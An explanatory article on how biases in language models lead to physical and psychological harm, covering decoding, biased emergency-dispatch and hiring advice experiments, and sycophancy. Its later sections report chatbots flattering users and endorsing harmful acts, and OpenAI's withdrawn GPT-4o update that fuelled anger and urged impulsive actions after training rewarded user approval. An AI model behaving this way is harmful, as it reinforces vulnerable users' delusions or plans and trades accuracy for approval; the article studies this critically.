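# When the biases of a text-predicting model cause real-world harm

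## What text prediction, bias, harm and agency mean

A language model is a computer program that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Other software generates writing by using these probabilities to pick one piece, adding it to the end and running the model again. Chatbots, coding assistants and a growing range of automated services run on language models. The probabilities are skewed in consistent ways. For instance, some models link certain jobs with men, and many tend to agree with the user.

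A bias of this sort is a pattern in numbers, and it harms someone only when something connects it to them. That connection may be a reader who follows the model's advice, a machine that carries out its instructions, or a system that chooses its outputs for the effects they will have. Much of AI safety research is about the last case.

### How a text predictor works

Language models work on tokens, pieces of text about as long as a word or part of one. The probability that a model gives to a whole passage is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn, given everything before it:

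P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

In training, developers run the model over text that people wrote. They adjust its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. The penalty at each step is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A token that the model rated at 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and one that it rated at 0.01 gives 4.6. In *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, the linguist Philip Resnik (2025) uses the same goal to define a language model as good to the extent that its probabilities match those of human text. Nobody can compare the two sets of probabilities directly, so developers use the average penalty, known as cross-entropy, instead. Cross-entropy has no term for fairness or for what happens after someone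 reads the model's output.

A model that has had only this training is a base model. Given a question, it may answer it or add more questions, as in an exam paper. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes three stages of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. In reinforcement learning, each finished answer is scored, and the parameters are adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely.

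Post-training uses far less data than the base model's training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) gives figures for the 7-billion-parameter versions. The base model's main training run covered 6 trillion tokens. The chat version was then trained on roughly 2.2 million sample answers, 260,000 preference pairs and about 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. A post-trained model still assigns a probability to every possible next token, but those probabilities reflect what scored well in post-training as well as what people wrote.

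### Bias as a tilt in probabilities

Bias here means a systematic tilt in a model's outputs, either against a social group or towards a kind of answer, such as agreement. Researchers look for bias by changing one feature of the text and checking whether the model's probabilities change. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) uses log-probabilities in this way to estimate how strongly a model links a group with an attribute. When the researchers checked the method on plain facts, such as which things are large or can fly, it recovered them well in nine variants from six model families, including both assistants and base models.

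An invented example shows how a bias reaches a reader. Someone calls about a man shouting in the street, and a model supplies the advice. The next word will be either "police" or "medics". The model gives "police" a probability of 0.55 when the caller mentions that the man belongs to a certain group, and 0.45 when the caller doesn't.

The word the reader sees depends on the rule that picks it. Under sampling, software draws the word at random according to the probabilities, so about 55 in every 100 calls that mention the group yield "police", compared with 45 in every 100 that do not. With the same probabilities, a system that always takes the likelier word gives "police" for every call that mentions the group and "medics" for every other call. Many systems fall between the two, using a setting called temperature (T) that raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to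 add up to one. In the example, the share of calls yielding "police" is about 60% when the group is mentioned and 40% when it is not at T = 0.5, and about 88% and 12% at T = 0.1.

The rule for picking words can also hide a bias in the probabilities. If the two probabilities were 0.95 and 0.85, always picking the most likely word would give everyone "police", and a test of the advice alone would miss the difference. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) counts decoding, the step from probabilities to text, as one of three sources of bias, along with the training data and the assumptions built into a model's architecture.

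### Whether harmful bias is built in

Most of the dispute concerns the training data. Resnik argues that better engineering can't remove harmful bias, because the bias follows from what language models are. Human text carries traces of what its writers thought, including their prejudices as well as their grammar, and a model that matches the text closely will pick up those traces too.

Resnik illustrates the problem with three statements that he takes to be statistically true in America today: a nurse is a kind of healthcare worker, is likely to wear blue at work, and is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. Working in healthcare is part of what the word "nurse" means, while the two facts about clothing are accidents of custom. Nobody minds a guess that relies on nurses wearing blue, but many people would object if a guest at a formal occasion met a man in a suit and a woman in a dress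 and guessed that she was the likelier nurse. All three statements are just patterns of words that occur together in text, and Resnik argues that prediction training has no basis for telling them apart.

He expects little from post-training. It replaces the biases of a vast number of writers with those of a small group of raters and the developers who instruct them. Norms also change; people stigmatised eyeglasses in the Depression era, for example. And the standard method penalises a model for straying far from its base version, since without that penalty it can drift into gibberish that still scores well. However, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 has no such penalty, though its scores come from answers that a program can verify rather than from raters' opinions.

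Resnik defines harmful bias by how far a model's output depends on information that it would be wrong to use. The natural measure is the divergence between two sets of probabilities, one computed with that information and one without. His printed formula takes the inverse, which would make bias greatest where the information changed nothing, but the plain divergence fits his description. The divergence in the police example is tiny, 0.02 on a scale where zero means no difference, but it is enough to reverse every recommendation.

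Readers raised objections when a preprint of the paper appeared in Language Log's *Stochastic parrots extended*. Several pointed out that people are biased too. One commenter argued that if most women at a party of surgeons and nurses are nurses, it is sound to guess that a woman there is a nurse. Resnik replied, with the caveat that he had not finished thinking it through, that a bank that estimates the risk of default from group membership alone ignores everything else it could know about the applicant. This answers the argument for relying on crude base rates, but not the case where group membership still improves the estimate after the bank has accounted for income and credit history. In that case, the objection to using it has to be a moral one. Resnik would probably accept this, since he holds that calling a bias harmful is always a value judgement.

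The education writer Stephen Downes thought it unclear whether models really fail to distinguish what is common in a group from what characterises it. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (Abassy, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has since provided evidence for his doubt. Twelve models rated general statements such as "Ducks lay eggs". They answered that most engineers are male, but still rated "Engineers are male" as inaccurate and overreaching. Most of the larger models also rejected "Canadians are right-handed", although the great majority of Canadians are. So these models do draw the distinction. But all twelve had gone through post-training, which leaves open whether prediction alone would have been enough. Resnik had also discounted such evidence in advance, arguing that answers to direct questions need not reveal the associations at work elsewhere in a model.

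*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) examined both a model's outputs and its internals. The study gave Gemma-3-12B, a post-trained open model from Google, 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that matched on income, credit score and other details but carried names typical of Black or of White Americans. Software restricted the model to two answers, approve or deny, and took the more likely one. Neither the approval rates nor the margin between the two answers differed between the groups, so taking the more likely answer was not hiding a bias in how likely each answer was. Inside the model, however, the average difference between its representations of the two sets of applications grew from layer to layer. When the researchers scaled that difference up and added it back at the middle layers, almost all the decisions flipped in one direction, and few did in the other.

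That result supports Resnik's claim that biased associations survive post-training, but it counts against any claim that biased decisions must follow. The fairness may be fragile, though. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that realistic detail in hiring prompts, such as a description of company culture, brought back race and gender gaps of up to 12% in models that had looked fair in simpler tests. Resnik limits his thesis to general-purpose models trained on huge, unselected samples of text.

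### Physical and psychological harm

All of these are measurements of models. Resnik searched for systematic studies of real-world harm to people and asked experts, but found it surprisingly hard to locate any.

Physical harm is injury, illness or death. Psychological harm is damage to a person's mental health or ability to cope with daily life, such as a worsening delusion or a push towards self-injury. Momentary offence is not serious enough to count. Being refused a mortgage is a different kind of wrong. So is eviction, though it may lead to physical or psychological harm.

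In the police example, the word on the screen harms the man only if a reader follows the advice and the resulting visit injures him. Suppose that half of all readers follow the advice, and that a police visit injures the man in 2 more cases out of 100 than a medical visit would. Under sampling, the tilt then adds 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.001 injuries per call, or one for every thousand calls that mention the group. With the same model probabilities, it adds ten per thousand if the system always takes the likelier word, and none if readers ignore the advice.

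### Having effects, predicting them and choosing them

Discussions of AI risk often fail to distinguish between affecting the world, being able to predict effects, and choosing outputs for their effects. A misprinted map can lead a walker over a cliff without predicting anything. A flood simulation predicts what would happen if a dam broke, but does not act on that prediction. A chess program estimates where each move leads and plays the one with the best expected result.

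Agency means choosing outputs or actions because of their expected outcomes. A text predictor can affect the world without agency, because it has effects whenever people act on its output. It may also contain a model of consequences, which is an internal representation it can use to predict what would follow from an output or action. Such a model should help it predict human writing, which is full of causes and results, but having one does not amount to agency.

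In the police example, suppose the model's internal representation correctly implies that a police visit would end badly. A pure predictor would still assign "police" a probability of 0.55 if such passages tend to continue that way. A system that chose its words to keep the man safe would switch to "medics".

Industry usage is looser. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, adapt over many uncertain steps and interact with its environment under little or no human oversight. This definition describes a kind of product and combines having goals with having tools and independence. In the narrower sense, a script that clicks through a fixed series of web pages has no agency, but a system that only answers questions could have it if it chose its answers for their results.

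A system can cause harm without agency, and one that has agency need not be malicious. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that even catastrophe would need neither consciousness nor hostility in a machine, and that people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy. Agency changes how a system responds to obstacles. If a dispatcher learns to ignore a model's biased advice, the bias does not change in response. But a system that selects outputs to achieve a result may find another way to reach it.

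### The puzzle about GPT-3

*Is the work on AI alignment relevant to GPT?* is an early and clear statement of the difficulty, posted on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI safety takes place. The post was prompted by GPT-3, a very large text predictor that OpenAI released in 2020. Researchers were discussing an AI's goals, its utility function and its capacity to deceive, but the writer saw none of these in GPT-3. Anyone who wanted to apply the theory to GPT-3 would first have to show that these concepts fit.

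In the discussion that followed, a sceptic compared GPT-3 to a graphing calculator. Nobody thinks a calculator is safe only because it is too stupid to see that murdering its owner would help it multiply numbers. The idea of goals doesn't apply to a calculator, however much computing power it has. The best reply was that engineers know how a calculator works because they wrote its program, whereas people knew only that GPT-3's training had reinforced successful predictions. Many different internal mechanisms could produce such predictions, and nobody could rule out that some of them involve a model of the world or goal-directed behaviour.

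The calculator example shows that a more capable system doesn't necessarily have goals, and the reply shows that a system trained to predict may still have them. Whether a particular system has goals therefore has to be settled by examining it. Post-training complicates this, since it rewards a model for more than matching text. Three later arguments build on this question. The first is about how a predictor could come to act as if it had goals. The second is instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different final goals give reason to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. The third is the proposal that a predictor without goals could be the safe kind of AI.

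Four questions keep these matters apart in any particular case:

1. What is the tilt?
2. Who or what acts on the output?
3. Does the model represent the consequences?
4. Does it choose its outputs because of them?

In the police example, the model is ten points more likely to predict "police" when a call mentions the group, and the person who reads the advice acts on it. The model may or may not represent what a police visit leads to, but the ten-point difference is the same either way, and the model does not choose the word to bring about that result.

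## Biased advice in a mental health emergency

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) describes a web experiment that closely resembled the police example. Between May and December 2021, 954 participants read summaries of calls to a crisis hotline and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. Some participants had advice from a language model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The police example assumed that half of all readers would follow the model's advice, whereas this experiment measured what participants actually did.

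### The crisis hotline experiment

The team recruited 438 clinicians by emailing staff at hospitals in the United States and Canada, and 516 non-experts through social media and university mailing lists. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious hotline, all about men in mental health emergencies. For each participant and summary, the team randomly assigned the man's race (Caucasian or African-American) and religion (Muslim or not stated). The same emergency therefore involved different men for different participants, so its details could not explain a consistent gap between racial or religious groups in how often participants called the police.

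The researchers told participants to call the police only if they believed the man might turn violent, and otherwise to send medical help. The wrong choice could hurt someone, because a violent man may injure the medics and a police visit may put a nonviolent man at risk.

One group decided without advice, and the other four saw recommendations from GPT-2, a smaller predecessor of GPT-3. In two of these groups, the model was equally likely to suggest calling the police whatever the man's race or religion. In the other two, it was much more likely to suggest this for African-American and Muslim men. The researchers created this bias by fine-tuning GPT-2 (training it further) on 2,000 short example sentences. GPT-2 was originally trained on 8 million web pages, so it took very little additional text to make its recommendations consistently biased.

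The team also varied the wording of the advice. Two groups saw what the paper calls prescriptive advice, an instruction such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Two other groups saw descriptive advice. They saw the message "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence", or no flag if the model would have recommended medical help. Each of the five groups had between 79 and 102 clinicians and between 94 and 114 non-experts.

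The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 30% chance means odds of 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43. Here the odds ratio is the odds of a police call for African-American men divided by the odds for Caucasian men, or the odds for Muslim men divided by the odds for men of no stated religion. A value of 1 means no difference, and a value above 1 means more police calls for the African-American or Muslim men. The estimates account for differences in how readily participants call the police and in how alarming the summaries are.

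| Advice | Clinicians, African-American men | Clinicians, Muslim men | Non-experts, African-American men | Non-experts, Muslim men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Unbiased instruction | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| Biased instruction | 1.54 | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.72 |
| Unbiased flag | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.14 | 0.78 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

Only the four values for biased instructions differ significantly from 1. Without advice, neither clinicians nor non-experts showed a detectable bias. With biased instructions, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men, and clinicians were not significantly less affected than non-experts.

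Suppose a clinician would call the police for a Caucasian man in a given emergency 30% of the time, which is odds of 0.43. Multiplying those odds by the odds ratio of 1.54 gives 0.66, or a probability of about 40%. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.06 to 2.25, which gives probabilities from about 31% to 49%, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The police example used an invented rate of 2 extra injuries per 100 police visits. At that rate, ten more visits per 100 calls would mean two more injuries per thousand calls.

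Adam and colleagues also estimated how much a recommendation to call the police raised the odds that a participant would do so. For biased instructions, the odds ratio was 2.82 among clinicians and 3.82 among non-experts. If a participant had a 30% chance of calling the police when the model suggested medics, that chance would rise to 55% for a clinician or 62% for a non-expert when it suggested the police. So participants often went against the model's advice, but they followed it often enough for its bias to affect their decisions.

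### Why an instruction worked and a flag did not

Under the rule participants had to follow, a flag for violence meant calling the police, just as the instruction did. Yet biased flags had no detectable influence, with odds ratios of 0.87 for clinicians and 0.99 for non-experts. In Nadis (2022), *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, lead researcher Hammaad Adam explains that telling people to do something leaves them little room for doubt, while describing the situation lets them interpret it for themselves. Readers given a flag rather than an instruction still have to turn a judgement about the man into a choice of response, and may go back to the summary to do so.

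The evidence that flags prevent racial disparities is weaker than the table suggests. For clinicians who saw biased flags, the confidence interval for African-American men runs from 0.76 to 1.65, which includes the 1.54 found with instructions. A rough test based on the published intervals divides the gap between the two wordings by its standard error. For African-American men, the result is 1.2 among clinicians and 1.8 among non-experts. For Muslim men, it is 2.2 and 3.0. Values above about 2 are hard to attribute to chance, so the benefit of flags is reasonably clear for Muslim men but unproven for African-American men. The evidence that people follow instructions more than flags is much stronger, because the intervals for that comparison do not overlap for either clinicians or non-experts.

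Flags may also protect people from biased advice only because people ignore them. Non-experts did not detectably follow the unbiased flags either, so they may have missed the benefit of good advice. Clinicians came closer to what a call centre would want, since they followed unbiased flags to some extent (an odds ratio of 1.57) and disregarded biased ones. Adam and colleagues can't say for certain why, but they note that the biased model recommended the police more often overall, and suggest that clinicians may have found so many police calls unreasonable. If so, the clinicians were reacting to the number of flags rather than the racial pattern. A model with the same racial bias but a more ordinary number of flags might have influenced them.

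It may also be hard to stop a description from becoming an instruction. Many real systems display a risk score, which is closer to a flag, but some used in pretrial release decisions tie each score to a recommended action. A call centre that sent police to every flagged call would also be treating the flag as an instruction.

The experiment has other limits. The calls were fictitious, so participants' choices affected nobody, and the team recruited clinicians and members of the public rather than dispatchers. Recruiting online also produced 2,347 duplicate responses from non-experts, which the researchers discarded. That was more than four times the number of non-experts they kept. The summaries stated the man's race and signalled his religion with remarks such as that he avoided alcohol as a practising Muslim. The researchers accept that a subtler cue, such as a name or an accent, might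 have brought out biases that participants already had. According to Nadis, participants also did not know that the model could be biased. The experiment took place in 2021, before most people had used a chatbot, and people today may trust such advice more or less.

The most important limitation is that the researchers introduced the bias themselves. The experiment shows how people respond to biased advice, but not whether an unmodified model would give such advice.

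### Bias in models that nobody set out to bias

Some evidence of such bias comes from medicine. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, a paper on emergency-department triage, cites a study in which researchers asked GPT-4 to describe a case of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. The model made the patient Black 97% of the time. The closest test for emergency calls is *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), but it covers police calls in general rather than mental health crises, and it tests models without people reading their output.

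In the audit, 11 models read transcripts of emergency calls and assigned each call a priority level. The levels come from a system that many American call centres use. They run from 1, for calls that need no police officer, to 5, for rare dangers that need specialised personnel, and level 4 covers violent crimes in progress. There were 15 pairs of transcripts, five each for religion, race and gender. In the religion and race pairs, only one version included a cue, such as a turban or the description "Black man". In the gender pairs, one version featured a woman and the other a man. The prompt included an instruction to judge only the incident.

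The researchers ran each version 30 times on each model in both English and Mandarin, with small changes to the caller's opening and closing phrases. This produced 19,800 outputs. For each model, scenario and language, they subtracted one version's average priority from the other's. They then averaged the absolute values of these differences.

In six of the scenarios, someone was committing violence during the call, for example in a stabbing or a hostage-taking. The average shift in these was 0.015 levels. The other nine were ambiguous, such as a man loitering near a monument, an abandoned bag, or a neighbour with bruises the day after screaming was heard. Their average shift was 0.207 levels, equivalent to the cue moving about one call in five by a full level. All 34 shifts of half a level or more came from ambiguous calls. The researchers seem to have grouped the scenarios after seeing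 the results, but the content of the calls supports the same division.

The same odds ratio changes a middling probability more than an extreme one, which may explain why ambiguity matters. An odds ratio of 1.54 raises a probability of 30% to 40%, but it raises 2% only to 3%, and 98% only to 98.7%. When a call describes a stabbing in progress, the model probably already puts almost all of its probability on one level, so a cue about identity can't move much of it. The same cue can change which level is most likely if two are almost equally likely. Because the audit always used each model's most likely answer, there may be differences in the underlying probabilities that the figure of 0.015 doesn't reflect.

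Human dispatchers also have more trouble with unclear calls. Guey and colleagues cite an analysis of 515,155 police calls in which dispatchers accurately classified 93% of in-progress calls and 83% of the rest. The audit adds that the caller's description of a person's identity can affect how a model resolves the uncertainty.

The shifts did not always follow the stereotype. When a man who left a bag at a subway station appeared to be Muslim, the average priority rose by 0.385 levels in English and 0.227 in Mandarin, but when a man loitering near a monument appeared to be Muslim, it fell by 0.233 and 0.261. Most of that fall came from a few models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which lowered the priority by 1.667 levels in English and 2 in Mandarin. The race scenarios were also mixed. In English, the average priority rose by 0.116 when a drunk man harassing people outside a bar was described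 as Black, but fell by 0.220 when a man who had followed the caller home was, with seven of the 11 models lowering it and only one raising it. The one study of human dispatchers and race that the researchers cite found that people tend to err in the other direction.

Post-training may have overcorrected, teaching models so firmly not to associate Black or Muslim people with crime that they now underrate some of the calls about them. Guey and colleagues raise this possibility for race but say their data can't settle it. A proper test would compare base models with their post-trained versions, but the audit covered only models that follow instructions. Alternatively, the cue may change how credible the caller seems, which the audit did not test. A caller who mentions a turban when reporting a man for standing near a monument may sound prejudiced, so a model might discount the report. An abandoned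 bag is a hazard whatever the caller's attitudes, so this explanation would fit the rise in that scenario.

If a model overrates a call, armed officers may rush to someone who is no threat. Underrating a call can also do harm, because the person who needs help waits longer. In the race scenario about being followed, the caller would get a slower response for having described the follower accurately. Most models also gave a woman who had been followed home a higher priority than a man in the same position in at least one of the languages, so the man would be more likely to wait.

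The average shift was almost the same in English (0.133) and Mandarin (0.128), but the size of each type of bias differed by language. Gender shifts were about twice as large in Mandarin (0.154, against 0.079 in English), so an audit in English alone would have missed much of the gender bias. Race shifts were about twice as large in English (0.109, against 0.055 in Mandarin), and religion shifts were somewhat larger in English. The Mandarin transcripts also used Chinese streets and institutions, so the setting may explain some of the difference.

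The choice of model mattered even more. The average shift for DeepSeek V3.2 was 0.269, about eight times the 0.033 for Llama 4 Maverick. These figures are less precise than they look, because the 30 runs used only ten different pairs of opening and closing phrases, three times each, with settings that remove nearly all randomness. The significance tests treat the runs as independent and so probably overstate the certainty of the results. The audit also measures only the difference in priority between two versions of a call, not which priority was right.

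### Whether people correct biased advice

A dispatcher who judged each call independently could cancel out a model's bias. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people do this when they screen job applicants. Each of the 528 participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four candidates had similarly strong work histories, of whom two were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified. Anyone who chose three of the four good candidates had to favour one group over the other.

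Participants first chose candidates without advice, then with recommendations whose racial preference the researchers had set. For well-paid jobs, they favoured White candidates 49% of the time both without advice and with balanced advice. When the recommendations favoured White candidates about 74% of the time, participants did so 75% of the time. They resisted the recommendations only slightly, and only when the bias was total, favouring White candidates 90% of the time when the recommendations always did and 9% of the time when the recommendations never did.

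Participants followed advice that went against racial stereotypes about as closely as advice that matched the stereotypes. The dispatch audit found shifts in both directions, so people might act on either kind. Even participants who rated the advice as poor were sometimes influenced by it. When participants in this group saw advice favouring only non-White candidates for well-paid jobs, they were 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates than when they had no advice.

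Brookings, a think tank, published the team's argument that rules requiring a human in the loop for high-stakes decisions don't solve the problem, because people can't adequately spot and correct the bias. The experiment supports this for close decisions. Four candidates were similar, so participants had little else to go on, and following the advice didn't mean choosing a weaker candidate. The recommendations never favoured the unqualified candidate, so the results don't show whether people would follow a biased model against clear evidence.

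Advice had less influence in a financial experiment. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 South Korean employees chose a pension portfolio, saw either an aggressive or a conservative recommendation from an AI, and could then revise their choice. About 81% revised it, nearly always towards the advice, but only about 37% of the difference between the two kinds of recommendation appeared in the final portfolios. If one recommendation had put 40 percentage points more into shares than the other, the final portfolios would have differed by about 15 points.

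These participants had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which may be why they moved only part of the way towards it. A call centre could try having dispatchers record their own choice before the model's recommendation appears. This would take extra time, however, and the pension experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show that the order mattered.

Advice can also fail to change behaviour at all. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, yet donations did not differ between the three conditions. This comparison would miss advice that pushed some people to give more and others to give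 less. Still, some of the people screening résumés thought little of the AI's advice and followed it anyway, so the two experiments together suggest that people's opinion of an AI adviser is a poor guide to its influence. People may be readier to defer on a question of fact, such as whether a stranger is about to become violent, than on a donation, which depends largely on their own values.

### AI in emergency call centres

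Emergency call centres in the United States already use AI, mostly for work other than deciding whom to send. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or only evaluating it. The 740 professionals surveyed thought that AI should start with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. Nashville has used real-time transcription since June 2024, and Orleans Parish uses AI translation, according to the US cybersecurity agency (CISA, 2025).

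Emergency call centres use AI most on their non-emergency lines. Many centres are short of staff, and the same people often answer both emergency and non-emergency calls. In Snohomish County, Washington, an assistant called Ava has handled more than 220,000 non-emergency calls since 2024, according to KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls*. One centre has used AI to cut its non-emergency call volume by up to 40%, according to NTIA's *AI-Driven Transformation in 9-1-1 Operations* (2025), a US government report.

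These assistants still have to judge which calls are urgent. The system that San Diego County launched in March 2026 can move callers to the 911 queue, according to Police1's *How San Diego County uses AI to answer non-emergency calls*. In Sparks, Nevada, an assistant answers every call to the non-emergency number and passes potentially life-threatening ones to a dispatcher. Some people who call a non-emergency line are presumably unsure how serious their problem is, and the audit found the largest shifts in calls of this kind. If an assistant underrates such a call, a dispatcher may never hear it, although callers in Snohomish County can ask for a person. The Sparks assistant also works in more than 30 languages, according to Police1's *How AI is helping a Nevada police department reduce non-emergency dispatch calls*, so testing its fairness only in English would not be enough.

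Tools for live emergencies are closer to a flag than to an instruction. Snohomish County is piloting a second assistant, Cora, which takes notes during 911 calls and offers dispatchers guides and suggested questions but does not tell them what to say. The police chief Christopher Ramos writes in *Governing AI in emergency communications* that pilots assessing urgency and routing calls remain limited in scope, and a person usually sets the priority and dispatches the officer. Intrado (2026), which sells emergency call technology, states that no AI system has the authority to dispatch help without explicit human approval.

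This is a vendor's account of how things should work, and human authorisation is weaker protection than it sounds. In the hotline experiment, participants made every decision to call the police, and the model's bias still affected those decisions. Authorisation helps the man in crisis only if the dispatcher does more than confirm the model's output. The danger would grow if a centre moved from tools that supply information to tools that recommend a response, especially for calls that are hard to interpret and at busy times, when dispatchers have little time to reconsider.

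Biased advice can influence people without any agency behind it. GPT-2's bias came from 2,000 sentences, and the researchers decided whether it would appear as an instruction or a flag. GPT-2 did not choose its recommendations in order to cause a police visit, though the experiment did not examine whether it represented what such a visit might lead to. The hiring experiment is an even clearer case, because no model was judging the candidates while participants worked. The researchers had fixed the pattern of recommendations in advance and presented it as advice from an AI. The pattern changed whom people chose, even though it had no goals or model of consequences.

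## Chatbots that agree with vulnerable users

In the hotline and hiring experiments, the people who read the advice were deciding about someone else, but a person who confides in a chatbot is personally at risk. The most important bias here is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. For many users it may only be annoying, but when someone has a delusion or a plan to hurt themselves, agreeing with them means supporting that delusion or plan.

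Besides agreeing with false statements, a sycophantic chatbot may affirm a user's actions, views or self-image, which *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls social sycophancy. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you", the reply flatters the user even though it contradicts them. There is often no fact to check such a reply against.

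Cheng and colleagues measured social sycophancy in 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Among replies that clearly endorsed or clearly rejected what the user had done, they calculated the share that endorsed it. The first test used general requests for advice, and human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48% higher, apparently in percentage points, which would put it at about 87%. The second test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are to blame for a conflict. The forum's users had judged every poster to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The third test used 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

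That last figure covers only the 1,432 harmful statements on which the typical model took a clear position, so clear endorsements made up about a tenth of its replies. The rest could still be harmful, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often interpret a neutral reply as support.

### How ratings reward agreement

Imitation of human writing may explain some of this, since people often agree with each other. But the models were more agreeable than the human advisers, which suggests that something else contributes. The comparison is imperfect because the human answers came from popular Reddit replies and professional advice columnists, who may be blunter than most people (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, an earlier version of the paper).

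Post-training is the likelier source of the rest. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company scores answers in reinforcement learning with several reward signals, some for accuracy and safety and others for whether users like the answer. People who believe they are in the right tend to like an answer that agrees with them. If they rate such answers higher even slightly more often than not, agreement gets a higher average reward and becomes more common, including in conversations that no rater saw.

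A small preference among raters can produce a large bias in the model. Suppose that two answers differ only in that one agrees with the user, and that raters prefer the agreeable one 60% of the time, or at odds of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. In the standard method, developers turn such preferences into scores and train the model on them. Training that reached its theoretical optimum would multiply the model's odds of giving the agreeable answer by 1.5^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for straying from the starting version. A model that began at 50% would reach 60% with β = 1, 69% with β = 0.5 and 98% with β = 0.1. Lowering the temperature in the police example sharpened the probabilities in the same way. Real training mixes several signals and rarely reaches this optimum, so the figures show only how far a mild preference could go.

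Experiments support the assumption about raters. Participants in the studies by Cheng and colleagues rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that agreed with users so readily that the company had to withdraw it. By OpenAI's own account, the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

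The update had introduced a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, so OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed.

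OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. Part of the problem was that the user trial, like the new reward signal, largely measured whether people liked the replies, so a model that had learned to please users was bound to do well in it.

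Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". He pointed out that OpenAI's published guidance tells its models not to be sycophantic. The model behaved in a way its developer did not want, but this does not show that it was pursuing a goal, because training that rewards agreeable replies would produce the same behaviour in a model without one.

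OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat it as grounds for delaying the release. It also acknowledged that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had not made a primary focus. It removed GPT-4o from the consumer app on 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

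### How affirmation builds up in a conversation

A single flattering reply may have little effect on its own, but it influences what the chatbot writes next, because the model generates each reply as a continuation of the whole conversation so far. Suppose a user writes that their colleagues may be spying on them, and the chatbot replies that the suspicion makes sense. The user's next message is likely to be more confident. The model then continues a conversation in which one side has made a claim and the other has supported it, and in most human writing, a conversation like that keeps going in the same direction.

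Differences in how often a model affirms a user compound over a long conversation. If a model affirms the user with probability 0.9 at each turn, the chance of ten affirmations in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At a probability of 0.5, the chance is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, which is less than double, makes an unbroken run of ten more than 350 times as likely.

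This assumes that the replies are independent, but in real conversations one affirmation changes the probability of the next. Suppose the first reply is affirming with probability 0.5, but each affirmation raises the probability for the next reply to 0.9. The chance of ten in a row is then 0.5 × 0.9⁹, or about 19%, instead of 0.1%. Dependence can also make a run of affirmations less likely, for example if increasingly alarming messages trigger a response that developers have trained for emergencies.

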